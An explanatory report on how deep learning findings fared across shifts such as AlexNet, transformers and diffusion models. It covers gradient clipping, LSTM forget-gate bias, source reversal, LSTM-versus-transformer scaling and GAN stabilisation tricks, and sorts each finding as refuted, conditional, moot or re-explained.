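# Deep learning findings that did not survive earlier shifts in machine learning

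## What does it mean for a finding not to survive?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks on large collections of examples. It became the standard approach to image recognition after 2012, and later to translation, image generation and conversation. Researchers have published many findings about which network designs work best, which training tricks help, and why those tricks help. But the field has replaced its standard models and training methods several times since 2012. Some findings that nearly everyone accepted before one of these changes looked wrong after it. Others turned out to hold only in special cases, or described networks that hardly anyone still builds. A fair number were unaffected.

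### How a network learns

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) begins with the task of telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. To a computer, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The program needs a rule that turns any such list into one answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Nobody knows how to write that rule by hand, so programmers write a formula with many adjustable numbers and have a computer adjust them until the formula gives the right answers on many examples that people have labelled.

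A neural network is a formula of this kind, made of layers of simple units that researchers call neurons because they loosely resemble the ones in brains. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Without the curve, any stack of layers would amount to a single layer. The weights are adjustable, and a network can have millions or billions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers faces or whole objects. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them.

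Training a network requires a loss, a single number that is higher when the network's answers are worse. Gradient descent is the usual way to lower it. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. Each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − η × (slope of the loss at *w*), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

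An example with one weight shows how much the result of training can depend on the learning rate. Let the loss be (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3, and start at *w* = 0, where the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, the loss falls to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the weight jumps to 6.6, the loss rises to 12.96, and every further step increases it. Somebody who had tried only the larger learning rate could honestly report that gradient descent fails on this problem. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training begins, whereas weights are adjusted during training. The number of layers is another hyperparameter.

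A network can also get a low loss by memorising its training examples, so researchers judge it on a test set that they keep out of training. Hanada warns against the common mistake of trying several designs and keeping the one that does best on the test set. The choice of design is then fitted to the test set too, and the score no longer measures how well the network will do on new data. To avoid this, researchers can choose between designs using a third set of examples, called the validation set.

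A network's architecture is how its parts connect, as distinct from the weights it learns. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can detect an ear as readily in one corner as in another. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps.

Developers today train most large models in stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a huge general collection of text or images. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set for a particular purpose, such as reading medical scans. They may also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes it more likely to produce outputs that score well. The score can come from people's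 preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

### Five changes since 2012

The first shift came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights, ran on graphics processors and made far fewer errors than its rivals. Within a few years nearly everyone in image recognition used similar networks.

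The transformer followed in 2017. At the time, the best translation systems combined recurrent or convolutional networks with attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh how much each word in a sentence matters to the one it is processing. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention and removed recurrence and convolution. Its model scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and training took much less time because a transformer can process all the words of a training sentence in parallel.

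Between about 2018 and 2020, large-scale self-supervised pretraining became the dominant approach to language tasks. In this kind of training, the network learns by predicting the next word of a text, which is hidden from it. Because nobody has to label the text, a network could now learn from a large part of the public internet. Many research groups stopped training a separate network for each task and adapted one large pretrained model instead.

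Generative adversarial networks were the leading method of image generation until diffusion models replaced them in most uses between about 2020 and 2022. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy images, and it makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

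The latest change on this list came in 2024. Developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback for some years to make chatbots more helpful. They then began applying reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to problems with checkable answers, and trained language models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size.

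Some of these changes added to earlier ones instead of replacing them. A language model of 2026 is typically a transformer trained first with self-supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. Every one of these systems, including AlexNet, learned its weights through some version of gradient descent.

### What "paradigm" means

Researchers often call such changes paradigm shifts, a phrase from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", when a community works within a shared framework. Results that do not fit the framework accumulate, a crisis follows, and the community adopts a new framework. Kuhn also argued that people on the two sides of a revolution may lack the common terms needed to compare their theories directly.

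The word "paradigm" means less in machine learning, where it refers to the models, data, training methods and tests that most of the field uses at a given time. This is closer to what the economist Giovanni Dosi in 1982 called a technological paradigm, a shared model of a technology together with the problems that engineers try to solve with it. A method that scores better or takes less compute to train is enough to bring about a shift, even without a crisis. Researchers can also easily compare results from before and after a shift. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, tested the transformer on a benchmark that other researchers had already used for older systems. Old findings can still be checked too, since anyone with the patience can rebuild the old network and run the experiment again.

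*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the current paradigm much more broadly, by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, relying on learning and search to turn these into capability, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. All five changes since 2012 fit that definition, so none of them would count as a shift. But the narrower sense is the one that matters for whether particular findings survive, and in that sense the field has been through several shifts.

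### The AlexNet shift in the publication record

Shifts in the narrower sense have measurable effects. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed more than 5,000 researchers who, in the decade before deep learning took off, had published at ICML or NeurIPS, then the two leading machine learning conferences. AlexNet surprised most of the field. Neural networks had existed for decades, but many researchers thought they were computationally impractical and lacked theoretical elegance.

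The data cover 2003 to 2022. For each researcher and year, Bao and colleagues measured persistence by how similar the text of the person's new papers was to that of their earlier ones. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers at the same conference in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then estimated how persistence was related to impact, controlling for fixed differences between people and between years, each author's previous record, and the number and standing of co-authors.

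Before 2013, whether researchers kept to their topics had almost no relation to their impact. From 2013 on, an extra 0.1 of similarity to their own earlier work was associated with an impact rank about 1.77 percentile points lower, although researchers who kept to their topics published more papers. Researchers with the most past success were also the slowest to change topics.

The effect is modest. After accounting for fixed differences between people and years, the full model explains only about 3% of the remaining variation in impact, and the main estimate uses data from about 2,700 of the researchers. Bao and colleagues report that the result holds under other estimation methods, but they tie it to the conditions of this unusually fast shift and do not present it as a general law of scientific careers. They attribute about a fifth of the penalty to the popularity of topics, and they cannot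 separate reviewers' tastes from real differences in quality. Still, the pattern appears only after AlexNet, as one would expect if the shift had lowered the value of older expertise.

Citations cannot settle what happened to the findings themselves, though. Work on an abandoned method loses its readers whether it was right or wrong.

### Four fates

This report uses four terms for findings that did not survive. A finding was *refuted* if it was false, or had no good support, even in its original setting. For example, cooks long repeated that searing a steak seals in the juices, but this was never true. Seared steaks lose at least as much weight during cooking as unseared ones.

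A *conditional* finding holds only under conditions that its authors did not state or did not vary. For example, a recipe written at the coast might say to boil an egg for six minutes. At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, so six minutes leave the egg runnier than intended. The recipe works at the coast, but its writer had never cooked in the mountains. In deep learning the condition is often the amount of data, the size of the network or a hyperparameter, like the learning rate in the toy case above.

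Other findings are *moot*, meaning that they may still be true but concern systems that few people now build. Similarly, drivers once learned to pull out the choke before starting a cold engine. That is still good advice for cars with a carburettor, but modern cars have fuel injection and no choke.

A finding is *re-explained* when the effect holds up but the accepted explanation for it is replaced. People who drained marshes near their towns had fewer fevers and credited the removal of bad air, but the fevers fell because there were fewer mosquitoes to spread malaria.

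How a finding failed matters to anyone who has built on it. If it was false, like the claim that searing keeps meat moist, they have to give up the finding and whatever followed from it, because no change of circumstances will make it true. If it holds only under certain conditions, it just needs a note saying so. An egg recipe that fails at high altitude works again on the coast or in a pressure cooker, and a deep learning result that fails with plentiful data may hold for someone who has very little. A rule about something no longer in use, such as the choke in a car engine, does no harm until somebody applies it by analogy to an engine it was never about. If only the explanation was wrong, people who relied on the effect can carry on as before. Towns could still prevent disease by draining marshes after the bad-air explanation was abandoned, but households that had burned incense to sweeten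 the air no longer had a reason to.

The four also require different evidence. Refuting a finding requires repeating the work in its original setting or showing that the original evidence never supported it. Showing that a finding is conditional requires varying the conditions to find where it stops holding. Showing that it is moot takes no experiment, only a look at what people build, so people easily confuse mootness with refutation. They stop discussing a result, and ten years later they remember it as wrong. A finding can also fall into more than one category. For example, researchers may find a new explanation for an effect just as the systems that show it are going out of use.

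Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, ask about this history because they experiment on today's networks and want the results to apply to later, more capable ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm, broadly defined, will continue, and says that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate if the paradigm did not. People in the field disagree about how much safety research would outlast a shift.

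## What became of the craft of training recurrent networks?

Until 2017, recurrent networks were the usual choice for speech, handwriting and text. They were hard to train, and practitioners built up a lot of practical advice about starting weights, step sizes and the order in which to feed in the words of a sentence. Much of this advice dealt, directly or indirectly, with the tendency of gradients to shrink or grow exponentially as they are passed back through many time steps.

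### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The running summary that a recurrent network keeps is a list of numbers called its state. The basic update is

```
h[t] = W·σ(h[t−1]) + U·x[t] + b
```

Here h[t] is the state after step t, x[t] is the input at that step (such as a word), σ is the simple nonlinear function that every unit applies, and W, U and b hold the weights. The network uses the same W at every step.

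Training requires an estimate of how a small change in the state at an early step would have changed the loss much later. The chain rule of calculus gives this as a product with one factor for each step in between, and each factor combines W with the slope of the curve. The simplest case is a state of one number, with no curve and no input, so h[t] = w × h[t−1]. After 100 steps, a small change in the starting state is multiplied by w¹⁰⁰. If w is 0.9, that is about 0.00003, and the early step has almost no influence on what the network learns. If w is 1.1, it is about 14,000, and a single update can change the weights far too much. Researchers call the first case a vanishing gradient and the second an exploding gradient.

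Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) worked out the general case, where the factors are matrices, in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. The slope of the tanh curve is never more than 1, so a tanh network's gradients must vanish if W shrinks every state it multiplies. The logistic sigmoid, another common curve, has a slope of at most 1/4, so a sigmoid network's gradients vanish even if W stretches states almost fourfold. Larger weights make exploding gradients possible but do not guarantee them.

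A vanishing gradient is hard to notice because the total gradient can still be large. Contributions from distant steps disappear while those from recent steps stay large, so the network keeps learning, but only about the recent past.

Exploding gradients had an easy remedy, called gradient clipping. If the gradient's length exceeds a threshold, the training program scales it down to the threshold without changing its direction. With a threshold of 5, for example, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size. Mikolov had earlier used a version that capped each component separately. In Pascanu and colleagues' tests, clipping lowered the test loss on a collection of folk tunes from 3.80 to 3.48, and on predicting the next character of English text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits. The loss on the training examples also fell, which suggests that clipping improved the training itself and did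 not merely prevent memorisation.

Gradient clipping carried over from recurrent networks to transformers, where it is now routine. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) clip gradients at 1.0 in both the transformers and the recurrent networks they compare. The original explanation for exploding gradients depends on multiplying by the same matrix W once per word. Transformers don't do this, so the explanation does not directly apply to them. Of the four fates, *re-explained* is the closest fit, although the original explanation remains correct for recurrent networks.

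Gradient clipping did not help with vanishing gradients. In one test, the network had to remember the order of two symbols separated by a long stretch of noise, and it failed on sequences longer than 20 steps with or without clipping. Pascanu and colleagues got the network to succeed on sequences of up to 200 steps by adding a penalty to the loss whenever gradients shrank during backpropagation. Most researchers changed the architecture instead.

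### The LSTM and its forget gate

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in the 1990s, adds a memory cell c to the recurrent network. Gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control what enters the cell, what stays and what comes out. In the standard version, leaving out some optional connections from the cell to the gates, each step computes

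```
z[t] = tanh(Wz·x[t] + Rz·y[t−1] + bz)    new content
i[t] = σ(Wi·x[t] + Ri·y[t−1] + bi)       input gate
f[t] = σ(Wf·x[t] + Rf·y[t−1] + bf)       forget gate
o[t] = σ(Wo·x[t] + Ro·y[t−1] + bo)       output gate
c[t] = f[t]×c[t−1] + i[t]×z[t]           memory cell
y[t] = o[t]×tanh(c[t])                   output
```

where σ is the logistic sigmoid. The fifth line is the important one. Along the direct path through the cell, the factor for each step is just f[t], the value of the forget gate. If the gate stays near 1, the gradient survives for a long time.

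At the start of training, however, the weights are small random numbers, so the gate's value depends almost entirely on its bias bf. A bias of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million, so the gradient has practically vanished after 20 steps. A bias of 1 gives a gate of about 0.73, and 0.73²⁰ is about 0.002, some 2,000 times as large. That is still small, and a task that depends on events 100 steps back would need a bias of 4 or 5.

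Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, recommended a forget gate bias of 1 for every LSTM. They had searched automatically through about 10,000 architectures for something better, but none consistently beat the LSTM. The bias was a much simpler improvement. Felix Gers and colleagues had suggested it in 2000, but many practitioners had never heard of it. It raised accuracy on an arithmetic task from 89.2% to 90.2%, just above the 89.6% of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler architecture. On artificial XML code it raised accuracy from 42.5% to 44.4%, still below the GRU's 46.0%. These modest gains matter less than the paper's warning that someone who left the bias at 0 might wrongly conclude that LSTMs cannot learn long-range dependencies. The advice is still good for anyone building an LSTM, but it does not apply to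 a standard transformer, which has no forget gate.

The same goes for most of what researchers learned about the LSTM's other parts. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tested eight variants of the standard design, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They ran 200 random hyperparameter settings for each combination of design and task, a total of 5,400 runs that took about 15 years of processor time. No variant did significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate or the tanh on the output hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing the input or output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but not on music. Tying the input and forget gates, so that the cell adds new content only as it discards old, made no significant difference. The learning rate accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results.

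According to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018), one research group later cut the GRU to a single gate and matched the original's performance with two thirds of the parameters.

One of the findings about gates was *conditional* from the start. Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that the forget gate mattered a great deal on every problem except language modelling, where the network predicts the next word. That was roughly true of their small networks. Yet they also trained larger ones with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. In these, removing the forget gate raised perplexity on news text from 81.4 to 100.8, which was worse than a plain recurrent network without any gates. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is in effect choosing, so lower is better.)

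### Reversed sentences and shortened gradients

A stranger piece of advice, from machine translation, was to feed the network the source sentence backwards. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one LSTM to read an English sentence and a second to write the French translation. Reversing the English greatly improved the system, raising its BLEU score from about 26 to 30.6 and lowering its perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7. An ensemble of five such systems reached a BLEU score of 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system.

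Reversing the English sentence brings its first words closer to their French counterparts. Suppose both sentences have 20 words in the same order. Without reversal, every English word is 20 steps from its counterpart. With reversal, the first word is 1 step away, the second is 3, and the last is 39. The average distance is still 20, but the first few pairs are now close enough for the gradient to connect them. Sutskever and colleagues thought this helped training get started, though they said they had no complete explanation. Reversal improved the translation of long sentences generally, although they had expected it to help the beginning of a translation at the expense of the end.

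Nobody needs source reversal any more, because attention lets the part of the model that writes the translation use any word of the source directly. The number of steps between a source word and its translation therefore no longer matters much. Source reversal is a clear case of a *moot* finding, since the effect was large and the experiment was sound, but attention has removed the obstacle that reversal got around.

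Standard transformers don't need truncated backpropagation either. Following gradients back through a whole book would take too much memory, so researchers training recurrent networks cut the text into short pieces, often 35 words long. They passed the state from each piece to the next but stopped the gradient at the boundary. The network could still carry information over longer distances, but training gave it no direct signal to do so. A standard transformer carries no state between pieces. It processes a whole window of text at once and sends gradients through all of it.

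During training, a language model normally predicts each word from the correct previous words, but when it writes on its own it must use the words it has just produced, mistakes included. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct words with the model's own predictions, more and more often as training goes on. They reported better image captions. Later that year Ferenc Huszár showed that the method has the wrong target. A model trained entirely on its own predictions does best by ignoring the earlier words and learning only how common each word is at each position, and no amount of data corrects this. His result *refuted* the theoretical case for the method, though the captions may well have improved. The method also fits transformers badly, because they train quickly only when all the earlier words are available in advance.

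### Were the newer recurrent networks better?

By 2017 several designs appeared to have overtaken the LSTM. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested this in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* by comparing the LSTM with two leading rivals, the recurrent highway network and a cell that Google researchers had found by automated architecture search (NAS). They gave all three designs the same number of parameters and automatically tuned each one's hyperparameters, which took around 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table gives perplexities for networks of about 24 million parameters on two text datasets, Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2.

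| Network | Penn Treebank, as first published | Penn Treebank, tuned by Melis and colleagues | Wikitext-2, tuned by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (in 2014) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Retraining with different random seeds changed the results by about 0.4 to 0.5, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. By that standard, the old LSTM beat both of its successors. On a third dataset, Wikipedia text read character by character, the LSTM and the highway network performed about equally well, and the NAS cell did slightly worse. The LSTM had improved by 20 points since 2014 through better tuning, better regularisation and details such as sharing weights between the input and output layers, without any change to its cell.

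Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more carefully than anyone had tuned the LSTM, so the highway network had less room to improve. If so, the earlier comparisons had tested well-tuned new designs against a poorly tuned LSTM. The claim that these designs were better than the LSTM on these tests was *refuted*, because it failed on the same data that had supported it.

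The tuned LSTMs relied heavily on recurrent dropout, in which the same units stay switched off for a whole sequence. Without it, the perplexity of the best LSTM on Penn Treebank rose from 58.3 to 64.5. Neither of the technique's two popular versions was consistently better. Penn Treebank has only about a million words, so a network goes through it many times and can easily memorise it. Gundlach and colleagues later trained a small LSTM on web text, which is so plentiful that memorisation is hardly a danger. The loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings of Melis and colleagues and 5.9 with no dropout. Recurrent dropout is therefore a *conditional* finding that holds when data is scarce.

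### Why the LSTM lost anyway

Melis and colleagues published their result in July 2017, a month after the transformer appeared. Within a few years hardly anyone used LSTMs for large language models, though not because they were badly tuned.

Researchers moved away from recurrent networks partly because these networks were slow to train. An LSTM cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Sutskever and colleagues' translation system processed about 1,700 words per second on one graphics processor. They spread its layers over eight processors and reached 6,300, less than four times as many, and training still took ten days. Transformers process all the words in a sequence at once during training, so they make much better use of additional hardware.

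LSTMs also make poor use of distant context. Sutskever and colleagues' network had to compress every sentence, whether it had 5 words or 50, into 8,000 numbers before it began to translate. A transformer keeps a separate representation of each word and can refer back to any of them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models predict each token (a word or piece of a word) depending on how much text comes before it. Near the start of a passage, LSTMs did about as well as transformers. LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers continued to improve through the whole window of about 1,000.

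The remaining cause concerns scale. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know where progress in training language models had come from. Others had estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. To break this figure down, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text:

- a modern transformer, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters
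- a "retro" transformer of similar size, in which they reversed four improvements made since 2017
- an LSTM with between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters, based on the recipe of Melis and colleagues, with a forget-gate bias of 1 and no dropout

They tuned the learning rate separately for each family at a range of sizes, then measured how much computation each family needed to reach a given loss. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss. This was their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable.

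The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The gap grows because the two families have different scaling exponents, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the computation, the transformer's remaining loss falls by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. Halving the remaining loss takes roughly 1,700 times the computation for the transformer and 31,000 times for the LSTM.

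Most other changes mattered far less. Newer activation functions, position encodings, normalisation and optimisers each saved less than a factor of 2, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the move from LSTM to transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so four well-known improvements had barely changed how transformers scale.

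Melis and colleagues were right that the LSTM was as good as its recurrent rivals at 24 million parameters. But a comparison at one small size cannot show a difference in scaling exponents, and those exponents mattered once companies began to spend much more on training.

To estimate how much more efficient the transformer is at the scale of real products, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computing budgets of 2023, about 100,000 times larger than those of their experiments. They estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times from all algorithmic changes since the LSTM, including a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to early transformers. These figures are very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the measured loss at the small end, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000.

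The exponents themselves may also be inexact. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also cut off the LSTM's gradients after 32 tokens, while their transformer trained on windows of 128. On the other hand, windows that short leave out most of the distant context where Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs weakest. Some earlier studies found that architecture hardly affects the exponent, but in 2021 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs on speech. The finding that transformers scale better is therefore fairly well supported, at least for small models, but the size of their advantage at the largest budgets is a guess. The comparison did not include newer recurrent designs, some of which can train in parallel.

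## What became of the tricks that stabilised generative adversarial networks?

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, were hard to train for a different reason than recurrent networks, which have a single loss to lower. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, so an improvement in one makes the other's loss worse. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014, and over the next few years researchers proposed many tricks to stabilise training.

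### How the two networks compete

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. In the original version both networks share one objective:

```
V = average of log D(x) over real images x
  + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z
```

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. If both networks are powerful enough, there is only one equilibrium, a point where neither can do better by changing alone. At this equilibrium, the generator's images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

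Goodfellow and colleagues already needed one fix. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated images. If it gives one of them a 0.001 probability of being real, log(1 − D) barely changes with the discriminator's raw score, so the generator learns almost nothing. The fix they suggested, called the non-saturating loss, trains the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. In this example, that makes the slope with respect to the raw score about 1,000 times as steep.

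Two other problems remained, mode collapse and oscillation. In mode collapse, the generator produces the same image, or a few kinds of image, whatever random numbers it receives. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) explained how this happens in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. The discriminator judges each image separately, so its gradients can push all the generator's outputs toward whichever image currently looks most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, but the outputs are now identical, so the gradients move them all together and never separate them. In oscillation, the two networks keep adjusting to each other without converging.

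### A GAN with two weights

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied oscillation in the simplest GAN they could construct. The real data is always the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, which is its only weight. The discriminator gives any number x the score ψ × x, where ψ is its only weight and a higher score means "more likely to be fake". The equilibrium is at θ = 0 and ψ = 0. If both weights change at the same time, with learning rate η, then near the equilibrium each step is approximately

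```
new θ = θ − η × ψ/2
new ψ = ψ + η × θ/2
```

Suppose η = 0.1, θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0. After one step θ is still 0.1 but ψ is 0.005, so the distance from the equilibrium, √(θ² + ψ²), grows from 0.1 to 0.100125. Every step multiplies the distance by about 1.00125, and after 1,000 steps it is about 3.5 times as large. A lower learning rate slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive. A positive ψ pushes θ down toward its equilibrium value of 0, but ψ is largest when θ reaches 0, so it pushes θ below 0. If the networks are updated alternately rather than simultaneously, the weights circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

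Mescheder and colleagues showed that a gradient penalty fixes this. It subtracts (γ/2) × ψ² from the discriminator's objective, so the second update becomes

```
new ψ = ψ + η × (θ/2 − γ × ψ)
```

With γ = 0.1, the distance is now multiplied by about 0.9962 per step on average, and after 1,000 steps only about 2.3% of it is left. The penalty works like friction on a pendulum. It has to be strong enough for the learning rate, and here any γ below 0.025 would fail.

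For images, the penalty applies to the squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the pixels. Researchers call it R1 when computed on real images and R2 when computed on generated ones. Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty makes training converge if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The proof does not cover training from a random start.

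### The tricks and the reasons for them

Salimans and colleagues had only intuitive arguments for their tricks, and hoped that formal guarantees would follow. They proposed five:

- Feature matching trains the generator to match the average values of the discriminator's internal features on real images. This keeps it from overtraining on the current discriminator.
- Minibatch discrimination lets the discriminator compare each image with others in the same small batch, so it can detect a generator that keeps repeating itself.
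- Historical averaging penalises weights for moving far from their own past average, which discourages orbits.
- One-sided label smoothing trains the discriminator to answer, for example, 0.9 instead of 1 for real images. The target for generated images stays at 0, because raising it would leave some bad images with no incentive to improve.
- Virtual batch normalisation changes how the generator rescales its internal values. Ordinary batch normalisation uses the mean and spread of the current batch, so the result for one image depends on the others. The virtual version uses a fixed reference batch together with the image itself.

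In tests that removed the tricks to see what each contributed, minibatch discrimination mattered most. Some of the tricks were disputed from the start. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), other researchers objected that one-sided label smoothing biases the discriminator, and preferred to add noise to both real and generated images.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, blamed the objective itself. With a perfect discriminator, the original objective measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. If the real data lies on a vertical line and the generated data on a parallel line a distance θ away, this divergence is log 2 whether θ is 1 or 0.001. It drops to 0 only when the lines coincide, so gradient descent has no information about which way to move. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the generated points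 would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. In this example it equals θ, so it shrinks steadily as the lines get closer.

Estimating the Wasserstein distance requires a discriminator whose score never changes too steeply. Arjovsky and colleagues ensured this by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. They claimed that their method did not require carefully balancing the two networks, and that training the discriminator to its optimum made mode collapse impossible. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that keeps the length of the discriminator's gradient near 1, and reported stable training "with almost no hyperparameter tuning".

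Mescheder and colleagues found that neither version converges in the two-weight example if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update, as is usual in practice. A gradient of length 1 keeps pushing the generator even after it has matched the data, whereas R1 and R2 pull the gradient toward 0. Still, the version with the gradient penalty often worked well on real images. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that this version might circle the equilibrium closely enough to make good images.

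Two more tricks became popular around the same time. In 2017, Martin Heusel and colleagues gave the two networks separate learning rates and proved convergence, assuming that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. This assumption fails in the two-weight example, where separate learning rates did not help. In 2018, Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This limits how abruptly the discriminator's score can change between similar images, without adding a penalty that needs tuning.

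### Were the new losses better?

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* They used the same architecture for every loss except BEGAN, which needs a different type of discriminator. For each loss on each dataset, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained the best one 50 times from different random starts. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on one graphics processor.

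They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues had also proposed. It passes real and generated images through a network trained on ImageNet and compares the means and covariances of their features, with a lower score being better. FID penalises a generator that fails to produce some kinds of image, but one that had memorised the training images would get an excellent score.

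| Loss | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Least squares | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
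| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the methods reach similar scores given enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating loss of 2014. The table only partly supports this. The ranking does depend heavily on the dataset, as the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty was the best on faces and the worst on digits. But on faces it beat the non-saturating loss by 25 points, while scores varied by only 1 to 3 points between retrained copies. The Wasserstein loss with clipping beat the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, though only negligibly on digits.

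The evidence about tuning is stronger. Every method was extremely sensitive to its hyperparameters, and none was clearly more stable than the rest. A poor method could beat a good one if it was tuned much more. As with the LSTM, a new design's best published score was therefore weak evidence that the design was better.

Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, described the earlier study's setting as limited and moved to larger images and deeper networks. There, spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues both clearly improved on plain training, but neither made it fully stable. In one comparison using the non-saturating loss, it took at least six hyperparameter settings to get an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty, while spectral normalisation did better with only two. Kurach and colleagues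 recommended using the non-saturating loss with spectral normalisation by default, and adding the gradient penalty if computing time allowed.

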